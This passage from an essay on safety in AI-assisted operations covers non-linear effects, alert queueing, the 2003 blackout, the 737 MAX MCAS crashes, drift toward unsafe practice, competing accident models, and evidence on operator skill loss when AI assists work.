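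The definition by Flehmig and colleagues covers both tests, because it also includes joint effects that exceed the sum of the separate ones. Joint effects can also fall short of the sum, as they did at Überlingen. Dekker and colleagues use a much stronger definition of non-linearity, in which an infinitesimal change in starting conditions can lead to huge differences later. The power line does not meet this definition, since a tiny change in current makes only a tiny difference to the reactive power. Many non-linear relations are just as harmless. Knowing that a control room is non-linear is therefore of little use in judging its safety until someone finds out where the disproportion lies and how large it is.

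### Four routes to a disproportionate effect

- Threshold: nothing happens until a quantity passes a limit. The hydrogen shutdown does nothing while the gas stays just below the flammability limit, and stops the whole transfer once the gas reaches it.
- Saturation: something with a fixed capacity is nearly full, so each addition causes more delay or strain than the one before.
- Reinforcing feedback: an effect loops back and adds to its own cause.
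- Joint action: causes that are harmless separately do damage together, as a hydrogen leak and a spark do.

Feedback needs some care, because a reinforcing loop can be linear in one respect and not in another. Suppose that each failed part brings down *g* others on average, where *g* is less than 1. One initial failure then leads to 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*) failures in total. Two initial failures lead to twice as many, so the total is proportional to the trigger. It is not at all proportional to the strength of the loop:

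| Further failures per failure (*g*) | Average total from one initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the size of the average accident, though nobody would notice the difference on a day when nothing fails. If *g* reaches 1, the average size has no limit, and in practice the failures spread until no parts are left to fail or they reach a part that can absorb them.

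### A saturated operator

Saturation matters for any control room in which one person answers many alerts. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an exact result for the simplest case, which has random arrivals and one server. If an operator can handle μ alerts an hour and λ alerts arrive, the mean time from an alert's arrival to its completion is

1/(μ − λ) hours.

In this example, an operator can handle 30 alerts an hour, or one every two minutes. The last column of the table uses a related result, that the share of alerts finished within time t is 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t). Here t is 200 seconds, the notice the hydrogen forecaster gives.

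| Alerts per hour | Mean time to completion | Alerts waiting or in hand, on average | Finished within 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 min 20 s | 0.7 | 63% |
| 24 | 10 min | 4 | 28% |
| 27 | 20 min | 9 | 15% |
| 29 | 60 min | 29 | 5% |

Going from 24 alerts an hour to 27 adds an eighth to the workload but doubles the time. Two more alerts an hour triple that time, and at 30 the queue keeps growing. A supplier could easily cause the first jump by making a forecaster slightly more sensitive, and the change would look like an improvement in tests of the forecaster alone because the forecaster would miss fewer leaks.

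The calculation assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times average two minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. The operator takes alerts one at a time in order of arrival, never drops one, and neither speeds up nor tires. The averages apply once the queue has settled, which takes several days at 29 alerts an hour, so an operator who starts a shift with an empty queue would see shorter delays than the table gives.

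Real control rooms violate most of these assumptions, which can lengthen or shorten delays. One leak can set off a burst of alerts, which makes delays longer. An operator who picks out the urgent alerts will respond to those sooner, while one who dismisses alerts unread will shorten the queue but make the plant unsafe. The exact delays therefore matter less than the shape of the curve. A manager who sees an operator cope well with 24 alerts an hour can't conclude that the same operator will cope nearly as well with 27.

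### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand and cost the United States alone an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The official investigation traced its start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, where two sets of problems overlapped that afternoon.

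| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The control room's alarm software stalls, and nobody notices |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that has briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The server that runs the alarms fails, and its programs move to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup, which has inherited the stalled software, fails too |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects at 44% of its rated load |
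| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects at 88% of its rated load |
| 15:41 | A third does the same at 93% |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line disconnects at over 120% of its rated load |
| 16:13 | At least 508 generating units at 265 power plants are out |

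The system had no alarm to warn that its alarms had failed. Each server failure automatically paged the computer staff, who began fixing the machines but did not tell the operators. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh. Several people phoned to report line problems, but the operators discounted the reports because their own screens showed nothing wrong.

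All four routes contributed to the result. The alarm failure and the overgrown trees acted jointly, since operators who knew about the first lost line would have had a chance to prepare for the next. The remaining lines became saturated because each lost line shifted its load onto the others. This also created a reinforcing loop, in which more load led to more disconnections and these added still more load. The threshold was in the protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit. On the fourth line, very high current and low voltage registered as a distant short circuit, so the relay, working as designed, disconnected a line that had no fault.

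That disconnection was the turning point. The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have averted the blackout. The eventual loss was about 41 times as large. After the disconnection, the grid held for about three minutes. Most of the damage then happened within about three more, much too fast for anyone to intervene.

Normal safety checks had not revealed the danger. Just before 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the first line. Industry rules required operators to prepare the grid for another failure within 30 minutes of the first, but the second line disconnected after 26. Testing failures one at a time is enough only if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. With 800 possible failures, there are about 320,000 pairs to test. The three tree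 contacts were also not independent, because neglected tree-cutting caused all of them.

The investigators emphasised the long-standing failures behind the blackout, which affected 50 million people, rather than attributing it only to a few branches and a software fault. FirstEnergy had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland area was, had no procedure for telling operators when their monitoring tools were down, and had let trees grow into the space beneath its lines. The investigators also found seven violations of industry standards, some by the organisations responsible for overseeing the regional grid. How disproportionate the blackout seems therefore depends partly on what one counts as the cause, since the last event before a disaster is often small while the neglect that made it matter may be extensive.

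It is also uncertain how much the alarm failure contributed. The investigators doubted that operators could have restored lines that had touched trees, so the remaining option was to cut off customers. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for this and did not try it by hand. Working alarms would have given the operators a reason to try, but nobody can know whether they would have cut off enough customers in time.

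The cascade also had limits. The disturbance weakened with distance, and dense networks of high-voltage lines absorbed it. Some areas, including most of New England, separated from the failing grid and had enough generation of their own to maintain power.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight JT610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX with a new flight-control feature, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

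The official Indonesian investigation found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so it was vulnerable if that sensor malfunctioned. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the aircraft's replacement sensor was not properly calibrated. Its false reading activated MCAS repeatedly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and Boeing had not examined the effects of repeated false activations. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect given the repeated activations.

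A miscalibrated sensor is a minor fault on an aircraft that compares several sensors but a fatal one on an aircraft that relies on a single sensor. When the wrong reading crossed its threshold, MCAS moved the aircraft forcefully, and its repeated activation gave the pilots a new emergency before they had understood the last. In Aviation Today, Bellamy (2019) notes that the investigation did not attribute the crash to a single cause. Its 89 findings also covered training, the pilots' reporting of problems, and official oversight of the design. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) adds that the investigation assigned part of the blame to Lion Air's maintenance and to the Florida firm that supplied a component.

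Five months later, a similar malfunction caused another 737 MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Authorities then grounded all aircraft of the type. Boeing said its most significant change to the aircraft was redesigning how the sensors work with MCAS. The second crash makes it hard to treat the first as a freak combination of circumstances, and suggests that the disproportion was built into the design. A test with one false reading and realistic pilot responses might have exposed it.

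FirstEnergy's alarm software and MCAS followed rules that people had written, and neither the blackout nor the two crashes involved modern AI. These events are evidence that automated systems and the people who depend on them can behave non-linearly, but claims about AI-assisted operations need other evidence.

Both cases are also relevant to blame. Dekker and colleagues observe that people tend to assume a large effect must have a large cause, and so judge an action more harshly when the outcome is worse. In a non-linear system, the number of deaths is a poor measure of how serious a mistake was. Some mistakes are still serious, and investigators can judge a decision by what the people who made it knew, as they did with FirstEnergy's missing studies.

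### "Linear" and "non-linear" accident models

Safety researchers also use "non-linear" more loosely, to describe models of accidents without a single chain of causes. Dekker and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. By "linear thinking" they mean reasoning along a chain from a premise to one outcome, a meaning unrelated to proportion.

A system is often non-linear in one sense but not the other. In the MAX, a false reading led to the nose being pushed down and then to a crash. This is a short chain, but the MAX's behaviour was non-linear because of the threshold. In an electrical circuit made only of simple resistors, the current in each part depends on all the other parts, so there is no single chain. The circuit's response is still proportional, because doubling the voltage doubles every current.

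*Safety causation models in complex sociotechnical systems* (Shirali, Zarei and Yazdi, 2024), a chapter of Zarei's textbook, sorts accident models by the looser sense of "non-linear". It classes Heinrich's domino theory, which pictures an accident as a row of falling dominoes, as a simple linear model, and Perrow's normal accident theory and Leveson's STAMP as non-linear models. Strictly speaking, a row of dominoes is also non-linear, because a slightly stronger push can make the difference between toppling none of them and toppling them all.

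Critics argue that linear models oversimplify accidents and should be replaced by systemic ones, which examine the whole organisation and the interactions within it. They most often criticise the psychologist James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model, which represents a system's defences as slices of cheese and the weaknesses in them as holes. In the model, an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason and his colleagues reply that they never meant it to describe a sequence of events. They say that accidents happen when several factors from different levels of the organisation coincide, often in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

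Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, examined this dispute using the derailment of an express train at Grayrigg in northern England. The accident, on 23 February 2007, killed one passenger and seriously injured 30 others. The train had run over a set of points (movable rails that guide trains from one track to another) whose connecting bars had failed. A joint had come apart and the gap between two rails was too wide, so passing wheels began to strike a rail. The blows quickly destroyed the remaining bars. An inspection five days earlier should have caught the damage, but the manager who had volunteered to do it forgot that part of the track, and the records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

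Underwood and Waterson analysed the official report on the derailment using STAMP, AcciMap and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation model, an adapted version of the Swiss Cheese Model. AcciMap, a systemic method that Rasmussen developed, charts decisions and events at every level from the track to the government.

All three methods led the analysts beyond the forgotten inspection to how the rail company managed maintenance. STAMP covered systems theory most fully. It required the analysts to describe who controlled whom and what feedback each level received, which the other two methods partly left out. It also took about twice as long as either of the others and spread its findings over several documents, while the others each showed the accident in one diagram. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss Cheese Model remains usable for systemic analysis, provided investigators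 apply it through a worked-out method and understand the systems ideas behind it.

This is a good defence of simpler models against the charge that they force investigators to blame the last person in a chain, but it is limited to one accident. The two researchers did not carry out the three analyses independently, so what they learned from one may have helped them with the next. They also worked from the same official report, which limited how much any method could add. Their study compares how the methods describe an accident and cannot show which would prevent more accidents.

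Researchers also disagree about which models are linear. Shirali and colleagues count Rasmussen's risk management framework among the linear models, whereas Underwood and Waterson treat AcciMap, which uses that framework, as systemic. More importantly, none of the three Grayrigg analyses measures the size of an effect. Their arrows and descriptions can show that loose bars led to more wheel strikes, but not that the damage accelerated or by how much. To find out whether a plant is close to a threshold, an investigator needs measurements and calculations, whichever kind of model they use.

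### Small input errors and AI forecasts

Flehmig and colleagues illustrate non-linearity with a minor sensor glitch that affects an AI system's output. If the operator is also slightly doubtful, the combination can lead the operator to ignore a critical warning. The paper gives no data for this, but invented numbers show that the example is coherent. Suppose the AI system normally puts the chance of dangerous gas during a leak at 90 per cent, and the operator acts on anything above 60. The glitch lowers the forecast to 70, and doubt raises the operator's threshold to 75. The operator would still act if only one of these changes occurred, but together they put the forecast below the threshold, so the operator ignores the warning.

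| | Operator's bar at 60% | Operator's bar at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 90% | Acts | Acts |
| Forecast of 70% | Acts | Ignores the warning |

Neither change matters alone, but together they remove the response completely. The example therefore involves both an interaction between the changes and a threshold. How often this happens depends on how close forecasts and operators usually are to the threshold, which only records from real control rooms could show.

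AI models can react strongly to small changes in their input. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers mislabelled pictures after alterations too slight for people to see. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published an example in which a model labelled a photo of a panda correctly with 58 per cent confidence, but labelled the same photo a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence after such an alteration.

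Goodfellow and colleagues offered the surprising explanation that the models were too linear. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of typical size *m*. Shifting every input by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the score, lowers it by about ε × *m* × *n*. A small colour picture can have 150,000 inputs, so the tiny shifts add up to a large change in the score. The only threshold is in the last step, when the model picks the label with the highest score.

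This explanation also suggests that a gas forecaster is less exposed to this danger, because sensor faults are not usually caused by an attacker who chooses the worst direction for each input. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. For 150,000 inputs, a random disturbance is nearly 400 times weaker than a deliberate one. A control room with a few dozen sensors also has far fewer inputs to add up. More likely problems are one badly wrong sensor, as on the 737 MAX, and a yes-or-no forecast that flips when the estimated chance moves from 51 to 49 per cent.

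Engineers can also use thresholds for protection. If a system follows the majority of three sensors, one faulty sensor has no effect. Flehmig and colleagues include a voting mechanism even in the simpler of their two hydrogen designs, and the safer design also checks the input data before relying on it. But majority voting fails abruptly when a second sensor develops the same fault, so a technician who calibrates all three wrongly defeats the protection in a single visit.

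### Operators and unreliable alerts

People's response to alerts might also have a threshold. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of people who worked with imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that an aid which was right less than about 70 per cent of the time was worse than no aid. This figure is the point at which a fitted line crosses from benefit to harm, although designers sometimes treat it as a sharp cutoff. An aid that is right 69 per cent of the time is barely worse than one that is right 71 per cent of the time.

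In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about nine in ten participants answered alarms roughly in proportion to the alarms' reliability, responding to about half if half were true. The remaining tenth answered either all of the alarms or none. A control room with one operator on duty can't rely on the average response, because that operator may be one of the people who answer none.

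Later experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) examined the share of alarms that were true. When half or fewer were true and participants could not check them, most participants left a significant number unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could check alarms against other data, although a heavy workload weakened the improvement.

When hazards are rare, an aid can be right most of the time even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose an aid makes 100,000 forecasts, of which 100 concern real leaks. It catches 95 per cent of the leaks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other cases. It is right about 99 per cent of the time, far above the 70 per cent mark. But it raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9 per cent of its alarms are true, and the later experiments suggest that many operators would start to ignore them.

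All these experiments used simulated tasks, and none involved a current AI system or an operator who had worked with one for years. Their most useful result for a control room is probably that people ignore fewer alarms if they can check them. But checking takes time, and in the queue with 24 alerts an hour, an extra 15 seconds per alert would raise the average time to completion from 10 minutes to 22.5. A company that wants operators to check alerts therefore also has to reduce the number of alerts or put more people on the shift.

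## Adaptability and how adaptation can erode safety

An operator who receives more alerts than anyone can check will find some way to cope, perhaps by checking only those from sensors that have been right before. Adaptability is the capacity to make such adjustments when the environment, the technology or the organisation's needs change. Flehmig and colleagues give the example of people changing an AI system's parameters and retraining its operators in response to new regulations or technology.

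Managers would plan that kind of change and know about it, but most adjustments at work are smaller, and nobody orders them. The chapter from the Australian Institute of Health & Safety quotes a definition that covers both, in which adaptive capacity is whatever enables a system to modify itself to keep or reach a desired state under stress. The desired state may be a safe transfer of hydrogen, but it may also be a transfer that finishes on time. Neither definition implies that adaptation makes a system safer.

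### Requisite variety

How many different responses does a controller need? Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, answers this with a game for two players. One player picks a disturbance. The other, the regulator, sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose a hydrogen terminal can leak in four places but has only two valves:

| Leak | Operator closes the hose valve | Operator closes the tank valve |
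|---|---|---|
| Hose | Safe | Gas at the hose |
| Tank | Gas at the tank | Safe |
| Pump | Gas at the pump | Gas at the pump |
| Vent | Gas at the vent | Gas at the vent |

Even an operator who always chooses the better valve faces three possible outcomes: safety, gas at the pump and gas at the vent. With a separate valve for each leak, the operator could make every outcome safe. Ashby proved that if no outcome occurs twice in the same column, then

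number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Here the minimum is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the terminal does worse. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. In his example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in light and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

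The law is a theorem about tables, so no invention can overturn it, but it sets only a minimum. Fifty valves are useless against a pump leak if none of them isolates the pump. The operator must also know which leak has occurred, because a regulator cannot respond to differences it cannot detect. If the hydrogen forecaster shows only "gas" or "no gas" and the operator has no other information, all four leaks produce the same warning and the operator has to respond to them all in the same way. Showing which sensor raised the forecast could then help more than adding another valve.

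One response can be enough if it suits every leak. The automatic shutdown closes everything, so all four entries in its column would be "ship safe, transfer stopped". Ashby allows for this by dividing the minimum again by the number of times an outcome can repeat in a column. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* notes that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, is false for this reason. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment by doing only two things, increasing or decreasing its random movement. A rigid safeguard can likewise handle many disturbances, but it stops the work each time. The forecaster is useful because it gives people time to choose a less disruptive response.

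### How systems stretch

Ashby's table lists every disturbance in advance, but real work includes some that nobody listed. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, asks what people draw on to handle these. Every system has finite resources and therefore a limit to what it can handle. A brittle system collapses suddenly when events push it past that limit. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch further by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities. A hospital emergency department does this after a mass-casualty event. At the hydrogen terminal, a crew faced with a puzzling forecast might slow the transfer, call in an off-duty colleague and send someone out with a handheld gas detector, even if no procedure mentions any of these steps.

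Stretching requires spare capacity. Woods calls a system saturated when current demands have used up its room to manoeuvre, and proposes comparing the remaining room with what upcoming events will need. An operator who can handle 30 alerts an hour and receives 24 has room for six more, so a cold night that adds eight an hour will saturate them.

Woods describes three ways in which adaptation breaks down. In the first, decompensation, trouble grows faster than people can mobilise a response. In the second, working at cross-purposes, each group solves its own problem in a way that makes another group's problem worse. For example, hospital units that protect themselves from overload can leave other units less room to adapt. In the third, people stick to an approach that used to work and explain away evidence against it. Woods's example is the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*.

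Some companies that run large computer networks prepare for surprises by accepting small failures, even during important periods, and reviewing them without blame. They expect the next failure to be different, so they use each review to practice noticing, coordinating and recovering.

Woods's evidence is mainly case studies, and it is easy to call an organisation brittle after it has collapsed. His measure of remaining capacity is more useful because managers can apply it beforehand. He points out that they often don't, because staff fill the gaps in a brittle system so well that it appears to need no spare capacity, and someone under pressure to produce more removes that capacity.

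### Migration towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how everyday work can drift towards unsafe practice. Any job leaves people some freedom in how to do it, within three boundaries. Past one boundary the organisation goes bankrupt, past another the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Working practice varies slightly all the time, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. People tend to keep the variations that save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. Together, these preferences move practice away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards the boundary of safe performance, even if nobody wants more risk.

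Backup safeguards hide the boundary at which people would otherwise stop. Suppose a terminal needs its two independent barriers ten times a year, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. Both fail together about once in 1,000 years. If the crew stops maintaining one barrier, the expected interval between accidents shrinks to ten years. The crew still has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the next year without an accident, and a 60 per cent chance of getting through the next five, so its experience will seem to confirm that the barrier was unnecessary. The crew that relies on the other barrier may not know about the change, although it reduces that crew's safety margin too.

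Rasmussen's main case is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to decisions in ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operation. Lorry companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, the ship carried too many passengers, and managers moved it to a port where docking required a different procedure and put the crew under time pressure. People in separate departments each tried to be cost-effective, and none could see the combined effect of their decisions. Rasmussen concludes that if one trigger had been absent, another would probably have caused an accident later.

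That conclusion is hard to test. Rasmussen cites court reports on the disasters at Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, but there are no such reports on companies that faced similar pressure without a disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation of his account, reproduces the drift towards dangerous operation in a variety of scenarios. This shows that these pressures are enough to cause drift if they work as he describes. Finding out how often they do so in real companies would require field data.

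Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. He is sceptical of just adding margin, because people tend to use it up, as he thinks they did with ships' radar and anti-lock brakes. The hydrogen forecaster adds this kind of margin, and a company could easily use up the 200 seconds of warning by pumping faster or leaving one operator in charge of two ships. Safety campaigns counteract this tendency, but in Rasmussen's view only while they continue.

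Some boundaries can't be made visible. Gas detectors can show how close the air is to the flammability limit, but no instrument shows how many silent hours an operator can safely leave unchecked. Woods thinks boundaries keep moving and people are usually overconfident about where the boundaries are.

### Dekker's five features of drift

Drift is the gradual movement of working practice towards the limit of safety, through steps that each seem reasonable. Sidney Dekker developed Rasmussen's idea in a 2011 book, which the Australian Institute of Health & Safety summarises in five features:

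- Scarcity and competition: organisations lack money, staff or time, and compete with others, so they keep trading safety against output.
- Decrementalism: practice gets worse in small steps, and people take the absence of an accident after one step as evidence that the next is safe.
- Sensitive dependence on initial conditions: early decisions go on affecting safety years later.
- Unruly technology: new equipment behaves in unexpected ways once it meets real work.
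- Contribution of the protective structure: regulators, safety committees and risk controls fail to intervene, or add to the problem themselves.

A maintenance schedule illustrates decrementalism. If a company inspects its sensors every 30 days and extends the interval by 10 per cent each year, probably nobody will object to the first extension, which is only three days. After seven years, however, the interval is 58 days, nearly double the original. A manager who compares each schedule only with the previous one will not notice how much the interval has grown.

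"Sensitive dependence" is a poor name for the third feature. The term strictly refers to the effects of tiny initial differences, but the chapter's example is New Zealand's deregulation of coal mining before the Pike River disaster. This example shows that history matters, which is a weaker but better-supported claim.

The fifth feature is the most useful addition to Rasmussen's work, because it applies to the people who are supposed to stop drift. They face the same shortages as everyone else, and they often depend on the company for information. Boeing's MCAS is the chapter's example of a risk control that introduced a new danger. An AI warning system could do the same if managers reduce inspections because they have it.

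### Recovery and accident from the same adjustments

Work would stop if people did not adapt, although drift makes adaptation look like a slow form of rule-breaking. Rasmussen writes that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them considered one task at a time and could not foresee local conditions. Civil servants can achieve the effect of a strike just by following every rule. Even nuclear operators regularly modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons.

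An operator at the hydrogen terminal might learn from experience that one sensor reads low in cold weather. On a freezing night, the operator treats a forecast just below the limit as a warning, closes the valve and prevents an accident. The same operator might also learn that another sensor raises false alarms in the rain, and cause an accident by dismissing an alarm on a wet night when the leak is real. In both cases the operator notices a pattern, finds that it usually holds and acts on it to save time or prevent trouble, so an observer who watched only the learning could not tell which habit would cause the accident.

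Errors are easier for the operator to discover with one habit than with the other. If the sensor is accurate in the cold, the operator closes the valve too often, and someone soon complains about the delays. If a rain alarm is real, the operator may not find out until they notice the gas. People tend to correct adjustments that cause minor, visible problems, but adjustments that remove a check can continue for years, so a company has most reason to look for habits that remove checks.

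The Millstone nuclear power station adapted to cost pressure in ways that eroded its safety margins, then recovered through trial and error. Flach and colleagues describe how the new head of the nuclear programme spent two weeks assessing his managers, partly through peer ratings, then dismissed two vice presidents and demoted a third. The company hired a navy admiral to run oversight, brought in an independent external team and trained line managers to listen to employees who raised concerns. Some steps were mistakes, and the company had to offer two contractors their jobs back after dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Unlike before, however, objections now reached people who could act on them.

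### Hollnagel and Leveson on everyday adjustment

Erik Hollnagel makes everyday adjustment the source of safety. His book *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) contrasts two views. In "Safety-I", safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and safety work consists of finding and removing causes of failure. In "Safety-II", it means that as many things as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, Hollnagel wants to understand the 9,999 successes as well. He thinks that they happen because people keep adjusting to conditions that designers did not foresee, and that failures come from the same adjustments. Suppressing the variation to prevent failures would therefore also prevent successes. (His functional resonance method is a way of mapping how such variations combine.)

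Leveson calls Hollnagel's Safety-II "a giant step backward". She and Hollnagel agree that adaptability is valuable, and in 2006 they edited a book on resilience engineering with Woods. But she argues that adaptability has to be built into the system as a whole, whereas Hollnagel places it almost entirely in the behaviour of operators. She writes that industries that relied on operators in this way had many accidents and usually blamed the operators. In her own STAMP model, designers set limits and make sure that somebody or something can enforce them.

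She also denies that Safety-I exists. In 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that designers can foresee everything, and she notes that Hollnagel's book gives almost no examples or citations of people who hold the views it criticizes. She adds that after 200 pages of criticism, he recommends continuing the existing practices alongside his own. If so, the practical dispute is largely about where to put limited money and attention.

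Researchers also disagree about whether safety competes with productivity. Leveson says good prevention usually raises productivity, because accidents are expensive and people work more freely when a slip cannot cause a tragedy. This is plausible over decades, but skipping a check does save time during a single shift, and Rasmussen's model requires only that short-term saving.

Hollnagel is right that a safety department which studies only accidents will miss the work that prevents them. It might then abolish an informal telephone call between shifts without knowing that the call regularly reveals faulty sensors. But success is poor evidence of safety. In the example with two barriers, the crew that abandoned one still had a 90 per cent chance of a year in which everything went right, so an investigator who studied only successes could mistake a dangerous shortcut for expertise. To tell them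 apart, the investigator must know which barrier the shortcut removes, which requires the kind of analysis Leveson recommends. Neither side offers a controlled comparison of companies that follow the two approaches.

### Which part adapts in an AI-assisted operation

Many deployed AI models are fixed between updates, so an AI system is not necessarily the adaptable part of an operation just because developers trained it on data. The hydrogen forecaster can respond to new readings, but its rules for turning readings into forecasts stay the same until the supplier replaces them. If the company installs a new pump that leaks differently, the forecaster may become less accurate without having changed. A language model can take account of what a user typed earlier, but its parameters also usually stay fixed during use.

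| Part | What changes | When it usually changes | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Parameters and warning thresholds | At an update | The supplier |
| Operator | Trust, habits of checking, skill | From shift to shift | Often nobody |
| Organisation | Staffing, targets, procedures | Over months or years | Managers |

The example of adaptability in the paper by Flehmig and colleagues is consistent with this. People in the organisation retrain the operators and decide to change the model's parameters. AI-assisted operations are therefore adaptable, but mainly because they include people. Differences in the speed of adaptation also matter. Rasmussen warned that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. Here the operator adapts fastest, working around a model that may not change for a year.

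Herrmann's *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2024) treats continuous evolution as a basic characteristic of socio-technical systems. He wants users to decide whether and when to use the AI, to intervene in its work without stopping it, and to take part in redesigning it. He also wants the AI to offer ways of working that develop people's competence. These are design principles rather than findings. Herrmann and his colleagues checked an earlier version against 306 problems from 13 workplaces, only one of which involved AI. If he is right that people improve a system by continuing to exercise their skills, it matters a great deal whether they keep those skills when AI assists them.

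### The ironies of automation and the loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automating industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

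Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where hardly anything happens for more than about half an hour. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to judge whether those decisions are right. Taking over requires skill that people keep only by using it. The situation is also likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before despite having practised less for months or years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

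Some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Control-room work consists largely of such mental tasks, so the finding is discouraging for operators who rely on a forecaster.

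The best-known evidence on AI comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland, published by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, as part of a trial, four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the AI. The researchers looked back at examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

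| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so lack of basic training does not explain the fall.

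Whether the AI caused the fall is much less certain. AI was allocated at random only after its introduction, so the comparison over time is observational, and anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of examinations in the study had risen from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer growths with or without AI. The last row of the table partly supports this objection. Detection with AI was 25.3 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI arrived, although AI had raised detection in many earlier trials. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits a general decline at the centres.

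It also fits a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. But three months is a short time for doctors who had each done 2,000 examinations to lose a skill, especially as they still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. In that case, regular practice without AI would not be enough to prevent the decline, and doctors would need feedback on what they had missed. A stronger study would randomly choose which centres get AI and test the doctors at all the centres without it.

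*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, later found a related effect in people who were still learning. In the experiment, 52 programmers worked on a task that required an unfamiliar software library, and a randomly chosen half were allowed to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make people clearly faster at the task. Participants who asked it for explanations learned more than those who had it do the work.

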